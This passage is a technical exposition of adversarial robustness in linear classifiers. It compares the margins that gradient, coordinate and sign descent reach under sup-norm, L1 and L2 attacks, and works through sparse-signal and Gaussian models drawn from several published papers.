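The L2 solution loses 93 percent of the attainable margin under both sup-norm and L1 attacks. It withstands L1 changes of up to 1.93, compared with 28 for equal weights. Replacing it with either of the other two classifiers reduces the Euclidean margin by only 28 percent.

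The worst data point bisects the angle between (1, 0, …, 0), the best classifier under sup-norm attacks, and (1, 1, …, 1), the best under L1 attacks. Lara Benitez notes that the norm inequality is a special case of Buzano's inequality, which bounds the product of two inner products that share a vector. The shared vector that attains Buzano's bound bisects the angle between the other two. In 784 dimensions the two classifiers are 88° apart, so the worst data point, and with it the L2 solution, is 44° from each.

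### Data on which nothing is lost

The margin ratio is 1 if the data point lies along either of those two directions. If z has only one nonzero coordinate, the L2 solution uses only that coordinate and coincides with the L1 max-margin classifier.

Now suppose that all coordinates of z are equal to 1. The L2 solution then has a weight of 1 on each of the 784 coordinates, so its L1 norm and signed output are both 784. Its sup-norm margin is 1, and no linear classifier can do better. The large L1 norm does not reduce the margin here because each weight adds as much to the signed output as a sup-norm perturbation of size 1 can remove through that weight.

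Between these extremes, the margin lost depends on how small the weak coordinates are. In the table, the first coordinate stays at 1 and the other 783 vary.

| Value of each weak coordinate | Margin ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 0.034 | 0.069 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 |

An attacker gains little from very small coordinates because they receive so little weight. Large coordinates receive much more weight, but they also contribute much more to the output. The loss is greatest when the weak coordinates are of intermediate size and numerous enough to make up most of the L1 norm, while each is still much smaller than the largest coordinate. For a single data point, the ratio is exactly 1 whenever all nonzero coordinates have the same absolute value, however many there are.

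Dense weights are therefore not a sign of lost margin by themselves. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, derive an upper bound on the accuracy of a linear classifier under sup-norm attacks. They assume that both classes are equally common and that the classifier is equally accurate on each. The bound is proportional to

w·(μ₊ − μ₋)/(ε‖w‖₁),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average correctly classified inputs of the two classes. They point out that maximizing it leads to sparse weights, and suggest that very sparse weights in turn imply relatively robust predictions. The first claim holds in the sense that a classifier using only the coordinate with the largest difference between the class averages always attains the maximum. But if the difference is the same in every coordinate, equal weights attain it too.

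Sparse weights do not guarantee a larger sup-norm margin, even on the worst data point above. A classifier with a single nonzero weight, on one of the weak coordinates, labels that point correctly, but its sup-norm margin is 0.034, half that of the dense L2 solution. The margin depends on whether the weights are concentrated on the strongest coordinates.

A small margin can also be the largest one possible. If all 784 coordinates of z equal 0.01, the sup-norm margin of the L2 solution is 0.01, so an attack of 8/255 (0.031) easily changes the prediction. The ratio is still 1, because no linear classifier has a larger margin, and the attack defeats all of them. On the worst data point, the L2 solution has a margin of 0.069 when a margin of 1 is possible. A different training method could help only in the second case.

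Shi and Ding describe a similar limit for new inputs and L2 attacks. In their model, each class has a mean and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If the class means are 6σ apart, the best linear classifier is wrong on only about 0.1 percent of inputs. But the noise in a 784-dimensional input has a typical length of 28σ, so a perturbation of length 14σ is only half as long as the noise. It is also much longer than the 3σ between each class mean and the midpoint, and it can make any linear classifier wrong on almost every input. Gradient descent's choice of weights therefore does not cause this failure. Shi and Ding conclude that robustness to perturbations of this kind requires the distance between the means, measured in units of σ, to grow like √d.

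### Matching the training method to the attack

If the L2 solution gives up a large margin, another training method can recover it on the training points. Faghri and colleagues derive this from a theorem by Suriya Gunasekar and co-workers on steepest descent. For a chosen norm, steepest descent picks the update v that minimizes

∇L(w)·v + ½‖v‖²,

which balances the reduction in loss against the size of the update in that norm. The L2 norm gives ordinary gradient descent, the L1 norm gives coordinate descent, and the L-infinity norm gives sign gradient descent, which changes all weights by the same amount.

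For separable data, the exponential loss and small enough steps, the theorem says that steepest descent reaches the largest margin relative to its own norm of the weights. Faghri and colleagues combine this with the equivalence between maximum-margin and maximally robust classifiers. Their Corollary 1 states that steepest descent in a given norm converges to a classifier with the greatest possible robustness to attacks in the dual norm:

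| Attack | Training method that reaches the best margin | Penalty that reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sup norm | coordinate descent | L1 norm of the weights |
| L2 | gradient descent | L2 norm of the weights |
| L1 | sign gradient descent | L-infinity norm of the weights |

On the worst data point, these methods move in different directions from the first step. The gradient is always a multiple of z, so gradient descent starting from zero moves along z. Coordinate descent changes only the first weight, and sign gradient descent changes all weights by the same amount. The three methods produce the three classifiers in the earlier table for d = 784, and later steps only lengthen the weight vector.

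Faghri and colleagues observe that the result by Rosset and co-workers on a vanishing L2 penalty holds for any norm. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the minimizer approaches the maximum-margin classifier for the norm used in the penalty, which is why the penalties in the last column work.

Adversarial training can also recover lost margin. Under sup-norm attacks, gradient descent approaches the L2 max-margin classifier of the enlarged data set that Feng and Paudice describe. For our worst data point, that set is a cube around z, and the classifier points along the shortest vector in the cube. This vector has every coordinate of z reduced by ε, or set to zero if the coordinate is smaller than ε. With ε = 0.02, the weak coordinates keep some weight and the sup-norm margin rises from 0.069 to 0.11. With ε = 0.035, they get no weight and the margin is 1. Training against an attack of size 0.035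 therefore increases the margin more than fourteenfold, even though the ordinary L2 solution already withstands that attack.

Most data sets need a larger ε to reach the best margin. Tsilivis and colleagues show that adversarial training by steepest descent minimizes a combination of the training method's norm and the dual of the attack's norm, and that the dual norm has more influence as ε grows. At the largest ε for which the data remain separable, every steepest descent method converges to the same maximum-margin classifier.

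### Experiments with random linear data

Faghri and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data. They drew inputs with 100 independent Gaussian coordinates and labelled them with a random linear classifier, so the data were always separable. The ratio of coordinates to training points, d/n, was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, so the training sets ranged from 100 points down to about three. They used three random seeds per setting, trained for 10,000 steps and tuned the hyperparameters of every method. They measured robustness by attacking the training points with perturbations of various sizes and recording the largest size that caused no errors. They also computed the margins and compared them with the exact optimum from a convex solver.

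For each attack norm, one optimizer and one penalty reached the best margin or came close to it, and the pairs matched the table above. (The discussion of the results names coordinate descent for the L2 attack, but the corollary gives gradient descent.) Adversarial training also reached the optimum when run with the largest feasible ε. Coordinate descent remained slightly below the solver's optimum because it converges more slowly than gradient descent, and the L1 penalty fell slightly short because numerical errors rule out extremely small multipliers.

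The gaps between the methods grew with d/n, likely because each additional training point restricts the classifiers that could outperform the L2 solution. For example, with the single labelled point (10, 1), the best sup-norm margin is 10 and the L2 solution's is 9.18. If we replace this point with the two labelled points (10.5, −4) and (9.5, 6), the shortest vector in their convex hull is still their midpoint, (10, 1), so the L2 solution and its margin don't change. But the best margin falls to 9.5, which is the margin on the second point of the classifier that uses only the first coordinate. The ratio of the L2 solution's margin to the best margin rises from 0.92 to 0.97.

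The experiments use only three seeds, but the theory already determines which method should do better against each attack, so they mainly test whether the differences appear within a realistic number of steps. They are less informative about how large the loss can become, because Gaussian inputs are far from the worst case. In a single Gaussian input with 100 coordinates, the average absolute value is about 0.8 and the largest is typically about 2.7, which gives a margin ratio of about 0.46, compared with a lower bound of 0.18 for d = 100. With 150,528 Gaussian coordinates the ratio is still about 0.27, more than fifty times the lower bound, because the largest coordinate grows very slowly with d. A severe loss requires a few coordinates to be much stronger than the many others that also carry weight. Data with many training points and a sparse signal can also have this structure.

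## Sparse signals, where the L1 and L2 solutions part

A signal is sparse when only a few input coordinates carry information about the label. In the following example only one does, and the L2 max-margin classifier reaches only about three percent of the largest attainable sup-norm margin. Each input has 10,000 coordinates. The first equals the label, +1 or −1. The other 9,999 contain Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, independent of each other and of the label. There are 100 training inputs, and the classifier has no offset.

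A classifier that uses only the first coordinate makes no mistakes on such data, and a sup-norm attack must change that coordinate by 1 to fool it. Gradient descent approaches a very different classifier. The calculation below keeps only the leading terms, so its results are accurate to within a few percent.

### How noise ends up in the weights

Each labelled point has the form z_n = (1, ξ_n), where ξ_n contains the 9,999 noise values multiplied by the label. The squared length of ξ_n is about 9,999 × 0.04 ≈ 400 for every training point. The inner product of two different noise vectors has mean zero and a typical size of 4, so the noise vectors are almost perpendicular.

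The KKT conditions say that the L2 solution ŵ is a sum of labelled points with nonnegative coefficients. Suppose all 100 points are support vectors with the same coefficient α. The signed output at each training point is then about

α(100 + 400) = 500α.

The 100 comes from the first coordinate, to which every training point contributes 1. The 400 comes from the point's own noise, and the noise of the other 99 points nearly cancels. Setting the output to 1 gives α = 0.002. The small overlaps between noise vectors change the individual coefficients by around ten percent, so all of them stay positive and the KKT conditions hold.

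The weight on the first coordinate is 100α = 0.2. The weight on each noise coordinate is α times a sum of 100 noise values. This sum has standard deviation 2, so a typical noise weight is 0.004, one-fiftieth of the signal weight. Together, however, the noise weights produce 0.8 of the signed output of 1 at every training point, so the classifier has memorized the noise in its training set.

The average absolute value of a Gaussian variable is 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the L1 norm of the weights is about

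0.2 + 9,999 × 0.0032 ≈ 32.

The sup-norm margin is therefore 1/32, or about 0.03. The L2 norm is only √(0.04 + 0.16) ≈ 0.45, which gives a Euclidean margin of about 2.2.

On a new input, the first coordinate still contributes 0.2 to the signed output, but the noise is now independent of the weights, so its contribution is random, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The classifier errs only if this contribution is below −0.2, which is 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, so its accuracy is about 99.4 percent. An attack of size ε lowers the output by 32ε. A typical new input has an output of 0.2, so a change of about 0.006 per coordinate, roughly one-thirtieth of the noise already there, is enough to flip the prediction. At ε = 0.01, accuracy on new inputs falls to roughly 6 percent, while every training input is still classified correctly under attack.

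Gradient descent converges slowly, but this failure appears after the first step. Starting from zero, that step moves the weights in the direction of the average labelled point, which is only about 5° from the L2 solution because the coefficients α are nearly equal. The sup-norm margin is then already about 0.025.

### A proof that the L1 solution uses one coordinate

Let h be the average of the 100 labelled points. Its first coordinate is 1. Each of the other 9,999 is an average of 100 noise values and has a typical size of 0.02. The largest of them is about 0.08 in absolute value.

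As in the derivation of the general bound, the smallest signed output of any classifier w is at most its average signed output, w·h. If a share s of the L1 norm of w lies outside the first coordinate, then

w·h ≤ ‖w‖₁(1 − s + 0.08s),

so the sup-norm margin of w is at most 1 − 0.92s. No linear classifier has a margin above 1, and only a classifier with s = 0 can reach it. The classifier with weights (1, 0, …, 0) does reach it, so it is the only L1 max-margin solution, up to scale.

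Every weighted average of the labelled points gives an upper bound of this kind. By linear programming duality, the best of these bounds is exact, and here the unweighted average gives it.

| | L2 max-margin classifier | L1 max-margin classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on the first coordinate | 0.2 | 1 |
| L1 norm of the weights | 32 | 1 |
| Euclidean margin | 2.2 | 1 |
| Sup-norm margin | 0.03 | 1 |
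| Accuracy on new inputs | 99.4% | 100% |
| Sup-norm change that flips a typical new input | 0.006 | 1 |
| L2 change that flips a typical new input | 0.45 | 1 |

The two classifiers differ by a factor of about 160 under sup-norm attacks on new inputs, but only by a factor of 2.2 under L2 attacks. Guo and colleagues give a formula that explains the contrast. For a linear classifier with balanced classes and equal accuracy on both, the average L2 distance from the correctly classified inputs to the boundary depends on the weights only through the angle between the weight vector and the difference between the class averages. Many small weights therefore reduce this distance only by tilting the weight vector away from that difference. Under sup-norm attacks, each small weight adds its full absolute value to the damage.

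The margin ratio of 0.03 is close to the general lower bound of 0.02 for 10,000 coordinates. The L2 solution is nearly a multiple of h, and h has almost the worst possible shape, with one coordinate equal to 1 and 9,999 coordinates with an average size of 0.016. In the worst data point of the previous section, those 9,999 coordinates would have size 0.0099.

### Why the L2 norm makes spreading weight cheap

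Suppose the signed output at every training point is 1, with the first coordinate contributing a and the noise coordinates contributing m = 1 − a. The first coordinate then needs a weight of a, whose L1 and L2 norms are both a. By the calculation above, noise weights that add 0.8 to every training output have an L2 norm of 0.4 and an L1 norm of 32. Per unit of output, the noise weights therefore have half the L2 norm of the signal weight but 40 times its L1 norm.

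The L2 solution minimizes a² + (m/2)², because the squared norms of the two parts add up. The minimum is at a = 0.2 and m = 0.8, which agrees with the direct calculation. Other noise weights could have a smaller L1 norm, but each unit of output from the noise still adds at least 12 to the L1 norm, because no coordinate of h other than the first exceeds 0.08. A classifier that minimizes the L1 norm therefore puts no weight on the noise.

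Weight spread over many noise coordinates adds little to the L2 norm. A total weight W divided equally among k coordinates has an L2 norm of W/√k, but its L1 norm is W however it is divided. As in the two-point example, a tiny weight barely raises the L2 norm, so even a very weak correlation with the label justifies some weight. The L1 optimality conditions impose a threshold that the L2 conditions lack. The L2 solution is a multiple of the shortest vector in the convex hull of the labelled points, so it gives weight to every coordinate where that vector is nonzero. The L1 solution can only give weight to coordinates with the largest absolute value in its own weighted average of the labelled points.

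Memorizing more training points requires a larger L2 norm, because a single weight vector has to match more noise vectors. For n training points, with n much smaller than the number of coordinates, the signal weight is n/(n + 400).

| Training points | Signal weight | L1 norm | Sup-norm margin | Accuracy on new inputs | Change that flips a typical new input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
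| 25 | 0.06 | 19 | 0.053 | 89% | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 32 | 0.031 | 99.4% | 0.006 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.025 | above 99.99% | 0.012 |

With 400 training points, the classifier makes almost no errors on new inputs, yet a change of 0.012 per coordinate still causes misclassification. The sup-norm margin on the training set shrinks as the number of training points grows, even though new inputs become harder to attack.

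### Pruning and the choice of coordinates

If we know the signal is sparse, we can repair the L2 solution after training. Shi and Ding trained a linear support vector machine, which also seeks a large Euclidean margin, on 4,000 Gaussian inputs with 361 coordinates. The class means differed only in the first coordinate. They then set all but the ten largest weights to zero. They tested the classifiers with L2 attacks that could move an input only a limited distance along the true signal direction, so that the attacks could not turn one class into the other. The pruned classifier had nearly the same error rate as the ideal one, while the original classifier did much worse.

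In the one-signal model, the same pruning keeps the signal weight of 0.2 and nine noise weights of about 0.015. The L1 norm falls from 32 to about 0.33, and the change needed to flip a typical new input rises from 0.006 to about 0.6.

Shi and Ding also repeated their experiment with a signal of the same total strength spread evenly over all 361 coordinates, and pruning failed. The two data sets differ only by a rotation, and when the inputs to a linear model are rotated, the weights learned by gradient descent rotate with them. Gradient descent is therefore not biased toward signals that lie along a coordinate axis. The sup norm does depend on the axes, so a sparse signal allows more robustness than the L2 solution achieves.

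The L2 solution has a much smaller disadvantage when the signal is dense. Suppose we spread our model's signal over all 10,000 coordinates, at 0.01 per coordinate. An attack of size 0.01 then erases the signal, so even the classifier that points exactly along it fails. The L2 solution still fails at about 0.006.

### Weak features that carry real information

In the one-signal model, the many small weights come from noise. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies data in which the weak coordinates do help predict the label. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature matches y with probability p, for example 0.95. Each of the other d features is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is of order 1/√d.

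With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51.6 percent of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct more than 99.99 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the first feature alone. A classifier trained for accuracy therefore relies heavily on the weak features.

A sup-norm attack of size 2η = 0.08 can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. This moves each feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features now have exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. Their average, which almost always predicted the correct label before the attack, now almost always predicts the wrong one.

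Tsipras and colleagues prove that this affects every classifier, linear or not. If a classifier has accuracy of at least 1 − δ on unaltered inputs, its accuracy under an attack of size 2η or more is at most

pδ/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99 percent accuracy has at most 19 percent accuracy under attack, and one with 96 percent accuracy has at most 76 percent. The classifier that uses only the first feature has 95 percent accuracy with or without the attack, which equals the bound at δ = 0.05.

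The bound holds because the attacker can flip the weak features. An input with label +1 whose first feature is correct then looks exactly like an unaltered input with label −1 whose first feature is wrong. Inputs whose first feature is wrong make up 5 percent of the unaltered data. A classifier that is 99 percent accurate can err on at most one-fifth of them, so it follows the weak features on at least four-fifths. Under attack, following the weak features gives the wrong answer. The classifier is therefore right on at most one-fifth of the 95 percent of inputs whose first feature is correct, which gives 19 percent. Reaching 19 percent uses all the errors that 99 percent accuracy permits, so the classifier can't gain anything on the remaining inputs.

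A second theorem covers standard training on these data with a soft-margin support vector machine, which minimizes the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y w·x) plus a penalty on the squared L2 norm of the weights. Tsipras and colleagues analyse the loss over the whole distribution, so the result does not depend on a shortage of data. If η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, the trained classifier has more than 99 percent accuracy on unaltered inputs, but its accuracy falls below 1 percent under attacks of size 2η. Minimizing the loss under attack instead produces a classifier that gives the weak features zero weight. Its accuracy is p, both without an attack and under any attack smaller than 1.

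The proof uses the same property of the L2 norm as our calculation. All weak features are interchangeable, so averaging their weights never increases the hinge loss, and it lowers the L2 norm unless the weights are already equal. The optimum therefore gives all d weak features equal weight. When η = 4/√d, the sum of the weak features divided by √d acts as a single feature with mean 4y and standard deviation 1, and it receives at least as much weight as the strong feature.

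In the model by Tsipras and colleagues, a robust classifier unavoidably loses accuracy, whereas in the one-signal model the most robust linear classifier is also perfectly accurate. The strong feature in the Tsipras model also contradicts about 5 percent of the training labels. A classifier that uses only this feature can't fit the training set, so even the L1 max-margin classifier, when one exists, has to use other coordinates. The robust classifier gets those 5 percent of examples wrong, so a method that must separate the training data can't produce it.

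The two models also differ in whether attacks should transfer between classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues point out that classifiers trained on separate samples from their distribution rely on the same weak features, so a perturbation that fools one should fool the others. In the one-signal model, two classifiers trained on separate samples have unrelated noise weights, so a perturbation designed against one lowers the other's output by only about one percent as much and hardly ever changes its prediction.

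Both causes of weak weights can be present in real data. Tsipras and colleagues compare chance correlations to the imbalance between heads and tails in N tosses of a fair coin, which is typically of order √N. A standard classifier gives weight to these chance correlations. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. The L1 norm of the weights was 41 after ordinary training and 14 after adversarial training, although these numbers also depend on the overall scale of the weights. The test accuracies reported for the adversarially trained classifier, 70 percent without an attack and 75 percent under attack, cannot both be correct if they refer to the same classifier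 and test set.

### The best possible classifier for Gaussian classes

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derive the classifier with the lowest error under attack when the distribution is known. In their model, an input with label y is Gaussian with mean yμ and the same variance in every coordinate. If only one coordinate of μ is nonzero, say μ_j > 0, and the attack size ε is smaller than μ_j, an optimal classifier under sup-norm attacks is

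sign(x_j(μ_j − ε) − q/2), where q = ln((1 − π)/π).

Here π is the share of inputs with label +1, and the formula assumes noise of standard deviation 1. The classifier uses only coordinate j, which carries the signal, and no other classifier, even a nonlinear one, has a lower robust error. In this special case, a sup-norm attack can do no more than an L2 attack restricted to coordinate j, so the classifier that is optimal against L2 attacks is also optimal against sup-norm attacks.

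With equally common classes, q is zero and the rule is the sign of x_j, whatever the attack size. This rule also has the lowest error without an attack, so robustness does not reduce accuracy. With unequal classes, the threshold moves as ε grows. If μ_j = 1 and 20 percent of inputs have label +1, the threshold on x_j is 0.69 without an attack and 1.39 for ε = 0.5.

The one-signal model becomes a case of this model if we also add noise of standard deviation 0.2 to the first coordinate. The optimal rule, the sign of x₁, is then still right on 99.4 percent of inputs under an attack of size 0.5. The L2 solution from 100 training points is about 98.7 percent accurate without an attack, but an attack of size about 0.006 still flips its prediction on a typical new input. The distribution therefore allows an accurate and robust classifier, but gradient descent does not find it because of the small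 sample and the norm it minimizes.

Dobriban and colleagues find the best linear classifier under sup-norm attacks for a general mean vector μ. Its weights are the coordinates of μ after soft-thresholding, the operation that adversarial training applies to a single data point. Soft-thresholding moves every coordinate toward zero by ε and sets those smaller than ε in magnitude to zero. The robust classifier by Tsipras and colleagues ignores its weak features for the same reason.

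Suppose μ has one coordinate equal to 1 and 10,000 equal to 0.04, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the classes are equally common. Without an attack, the best weights are μ itself, and their accuracy is above 99.99 percent. Under an attack of size 0.05, their accuracy falls to 23 percent. Soft-thresholding μ at 0.05 removes all 10,000 weak coordinates, and the resulting classifier has an accuracy of 84 percent without the attack and 83 percent with it.

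### Useless features that do limited damage

A sparse signal among many useless features does not always make the L2 solution fragile. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) analyses a data set based on a construction by Wilson and co-workers. The first feature equals the label, and the second and third are always 1. Each training example also has five features of its own, which are zero in every other example. If the label is +1, one of these five equals 1 and the rest are zero. If the label is −1, all five equal 1.

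Khoury uses the squared loss, for which gradient descent from zero converges to the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm. On these data, this fit is also the L2 max-margin classifier, because its coefficients have the signs that the KKT conditions require. The classifier labels every new example correctly, but it gives some weight to nearly every feature that occurs in training, although only the first is useful. As the number of training examples in both classes grows, the sup-norm change it withstands on new examples approaches 1/4, while the classifier (1, 0, …, 0) withstands a change of 1.

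For 50 training examples of each class, Khoury's formulas give the values in the last column.

| | One-signal model | Khoury's data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training examples | 100 | 100 |
| Squared length of the part specific to one example | 400 | 1 or 5 |
| Weight on the label feature | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| L1 norm of the weights | 32 | 3.9 |
| Sup-norm change that flips a typical new example | 0.006 | 0.25 |

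The useless features in Khoury's data are too small for memorization to add much to the margin. When a training example's noise vector has squared length 400, a coefficient of 0.002 on that vector adds 0.8 to the example's output. In Khoury's data, a coefficient of about 0.01 adds only 0.01 or 0.05, so the label feature has to provide almost all of the margin.

The L1 norm also stays bounded as the data set grows, because each new example adds coordinates but the coefficients shrink in proportion. The coefficients of all the examples add up to about 1, half of it for each class. The features specific to each positive example have an L1 norm of 1, and those specific to each negative example have an L1 norm of 5, so they add about 0.5 and 2.5 to the L1 norm of the weights. The label feature has a weight of 1, which brings the total to 4 and gives the limit of 1/4.

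Gradient descent that starts from zero can't reach (1, 0, …, 0) on these data, however many examples there are. Every update is a combination of training inputs, so the weights stay in the space those inputs span, which doesn't contain (1, 0, …, 0). Khoury notes that the L2 solution is the projection of this vector onto that space. This also holds in the one-signal model, up to the small approximation error. The angle between (1, 0, …, 0) and its projection is about 10° in Khoury's data with 50 examples per class, and about 63° in the one-signal model.

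Adaptive methods such as Adam do much worse on Khoury's data. Starting from zero, they converge to a solution whose nonzero weights all have the same absolute value, so every useless feature counts as much as the feature that carries the label. This classifier assigns the label +1 to every new example. Even when that label is correct, a sup-norm change of 3/(3 + n₊ + 5n₋) reaches the decision boundary, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative training examples. With 50 of each, this distance is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for gradient descent, and this distance shrinks toward zero as the training set grows.

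## From the margin on training points to robust error on new inputs

The theorems on implicit bias concern the distance from the boundary to the training points, but an attacker perturbs new inputs. The relevant measure is therefore the robust error, the share of new inputs that the classifier gets wrong under some allowed perturbation. For a linear classifier under a sup-norm attack of size ε, this is the probability that a new input has a signed output of at most ε‖w‖₁.

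A margin on the training points does not by itself limit robust error on new inputs. In the one-signal model, the L2 solution withstands an attack of size 0.01 on every training input but fails on almost all new ones. The margin also can't rank the robustness of classifiers trained on different amounts of data, because in that model more data shrinks the margin but makes new inputs harder to attack.

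### A bound on the robust error

Tsilivis and colleagues bound the robust error when the distribution is robustly separable, meaning that some weight vector w* classifies every possible input correctly under every allowed perturbation. Their bounds apply to classifiers whose output times the label is at least 1 on every training input under attack. Among these, adversarial training approaches the classifier with the smallest L1 norm when run with coordinate descent and the smallest L2 norm when run with gradient descent.

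The bounds use Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of classifiers can fit random labels. We compute it by giving each of the n training inputs a random sign, finding the classifier in the set whose outputs agree best with the signs, and averaging this agreement over all choices of signs. If the set contains a good match for almost any signs, fitting the training data is weak evidence that a classifier will do well on new inputs.

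A sup-norm attack subtracts the same amount, ε‖w‖₁, from every signed output. With random signs, the subtracted amounts add up to ε‖w‖₁ times the sum of the signs, which is typically of size √n. Whenever that sum is negative, the best match gains by having as large an L1 norm as the set allows. The attack therefore adds at most

ε × (largest L1 norm in the set) / (2√n)

to the complexity. If the set contains all weights with L1 norm up to W, the largest L1 norm is W. If it contains all weights with L2 norm up to W, the largest L1 norm is √d W, which weights of equal size attain. This is where the dimension enters, and without an attack the term is absent.

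For classifiers with the smallest L1 norm, the resulting bound on the robust error is

(2/√n) × (‖w*‖₁ · max‖x_i‖∞ · √(2 log 2d) + ε‖w*‖₁),

and for classifiers with the smallest L2 norm it is

(2/√n) × (‖w*‖₂ · max‖x_i‖₂ + ε√d ‖w*‖₂).

Both bounds hold with high probability after adding a term that shrinks like 1/√n and is the same for both norms. The proof requires w* to have signed outputs of at least 1 under attack. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1/(2√n), but the proof in the appendix supports only the larger factor, 2/√n.

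In the one-signal model with an attack of size 0.5, w* is (2, 0, …, 0). The expression in brackets is about 10 for the L1 norm and 140 for the L2 norm. Since the bounds shrink like 1/√n, the L2 bound needs about 200 times as many training inputs to reach the same value. Without an attack, the expression is 4.5 for the L1 norm and 20 for the L2 norm, so the L2 bound needs only 20 times as many inputs.

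However, these are upper bounds, so a larger one does not prove a larger error. With 100 training inputs, both are uninformative because they exceed 1. In this model, gradient descent finds the ideal classifier if it trains against an attack of size 0.08 or more. The average labelled input has no noise coordinate above about 0.08, so the weighted averages of the enlarged training set include the vector (1 − ε, 0, …, 0). This is the shortest of them, because all have a first coordinate of at least 1 − ε. The limit of adversarial training therefore puts all its weight on the first coordinate, and its robust error is zero.

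### Sparse and dense weights and inputs

Yin et al. and Awasthi et al. earlier recommended an L1 penalty against sup-norm attacks because it removes the factor √d from the bound. Tsilivis et al. point out that the norms of w* also depend on the data, so removing √d does not always give the smaller bound. They distinguish four cases, according to whether w* and the inputs are each dense, with about d entries of size around 1, or sparse, with only k such entries.

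The following table evaluates their formulas for d = 10,000 and k = 10, leaving out constant factors and the common factor 1/√n.

| True weights w* | Inputs | Bound for the L1 norm | Bound for the L2 norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dense | dense | 30,000 + 10,000ε | 10,000 + 10,000ε |
| sparse | dense | 30 + 10ε | 316 + 316ε |
| dense | sparse | 30,000 + 10,000ε | 316 + 10,000ε |
| sparse | sparse | 30 + 10ε | 10 + 316ε |

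If both are dense, the L2 norm has a slight advantage of a factor of √(log d) without an attack, and the two bounds become similar as ε grows. The factor √d does not put the L2 norm at a disadvantage here because the L1 norm of a dense w* is √d times its L2 norm.

If w* is sparse and the inputs are dense, the L1 norm gives the smaller bound even without an attack, and it keeps this advantage as ε grows.

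If w* is dense and the inputs are sparse, the L1 bound is worse than the L2 bound, even against sup-norm attacks. The L1 bound multiplies the largest input value by the sum of all 10,000 weights, although each input involves only ten of them. The L2 bound uses the length of the input, which is √10. Under an attack of size 0.1, the L1 bound is still more than twenty times the L2 bound. The difference narrows as ε grows because the attacker can change all 10,000 coordinates, including those that are zero.

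The attack changes the comparison most when both are sparse. Without an attack the bounds are close, with the L2 bound slightly lower. But the L2 bound grows about thirty times as fast with the attack size ε, so the L1 bound is lower once ε exceeds about 0.07. Constant factors could move this threshold considerably.

### Simulations in 512 dimensions

To test these predictions, Tsilivis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on synthetic inputs with 512 coordinates, labelled by a true weight vector w*. They compared gradient descent, coordinate descent and gradient descent on a diagonal linear network. In that network, each weight is the difference of two squared parameters, and training tends toward weights with a small L1 norm.

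They first ran coordinate descent without an attack to estimate ε*, the largest sup-norm margin of the training set. They then trained all three models against attacks smaller than ε*, so that some linear classifier could get every training input right under attack. Using the same attack size as in training, they measured how much robust accuracy dropped from the training set to new inputs. For a classifier that withstands the attack on all training inputs, this drop equals its robust error on new inputs.

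With dense weights and dense inputs, the three methods generalized about equally well without an attack. Under adversarial training with few examples, gradient descent's gap was more than 20 percentage points larger than the other methods'. The bounds predicted similar results for both norms here, so they underestimated the advantage of a small L1 norm. Part of the mismatch may come from the Gaussian inputs. Some lie arbitrarily close to the true boundary, where even w* fails under attack, so the distribution is not robustly separable, which the bounds require it to be.

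When only four of the true weights were nonzero and the inputs were dense, coordinate descent and the diagonal network did better than gradient descent even without an attack. Their advantage grew when the models were trained against an attack of size ε*/4. When the weights were dense and the inputs very sparse, coordinate descent had no advantage over gradient descent at some positive attack sizes, as expected from the third case.

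The methods differ most at intermediate attack sizes. Past a certain size their results converge, and at ε* all solutions coincide. If a classifier withstands attacks of size ε* on every training input, the worst attack must move at least one of those inputs exactly onto the decision boundary, because otherwise the classifier's margin would exceed ε*. The boundary's distance to the enlarged training set is therefore zero in every norm, so all classifiers that withstand this attack tie, whichever norm a training method is biased toward.

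These results concern adversarially trained linear models. The comparison without an attack uses unperturbed inputs for both training and testing, so it does not measure how an ordinarily trained classifier performs under attack.

### Robust overfitting without noise

Adversarially trained neural networks often show robust overfitting, in which robust error on new inputs rises late in training while robust error on the training set keeps falling. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) show that this also happens in linear models when every label is correct, so fitting wrong labels, though a natural explanation, is not necessary for it.

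Their inputs have independent Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation 1, and the label is the sign of the first coordinate. The attacker may change every other coordinate by up to ε but not the first, so no attack changes the true label. The classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a robust error of zero. For any other weights, the robust error depends on two numbers:

- u, the cosine of the angle between w and the first axis, and
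- t = ε‖w⊥‖₁/‖w‖₂, where w⊥ is w without its first coordinate.

A new input counts as an error if its signed output, divided by ‖w‖₂, is at most t. The robust error is therefore

arccos(u)/π + ½ erf(t/√2) + I(t, u).

The term arccos(u)/π is the error without an attack. The other two terms, in which erf is the error function and I is a one-dimensional integral, give the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but the attacker can flip. When u is close to 1, this share is roughly the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies between −t and t.

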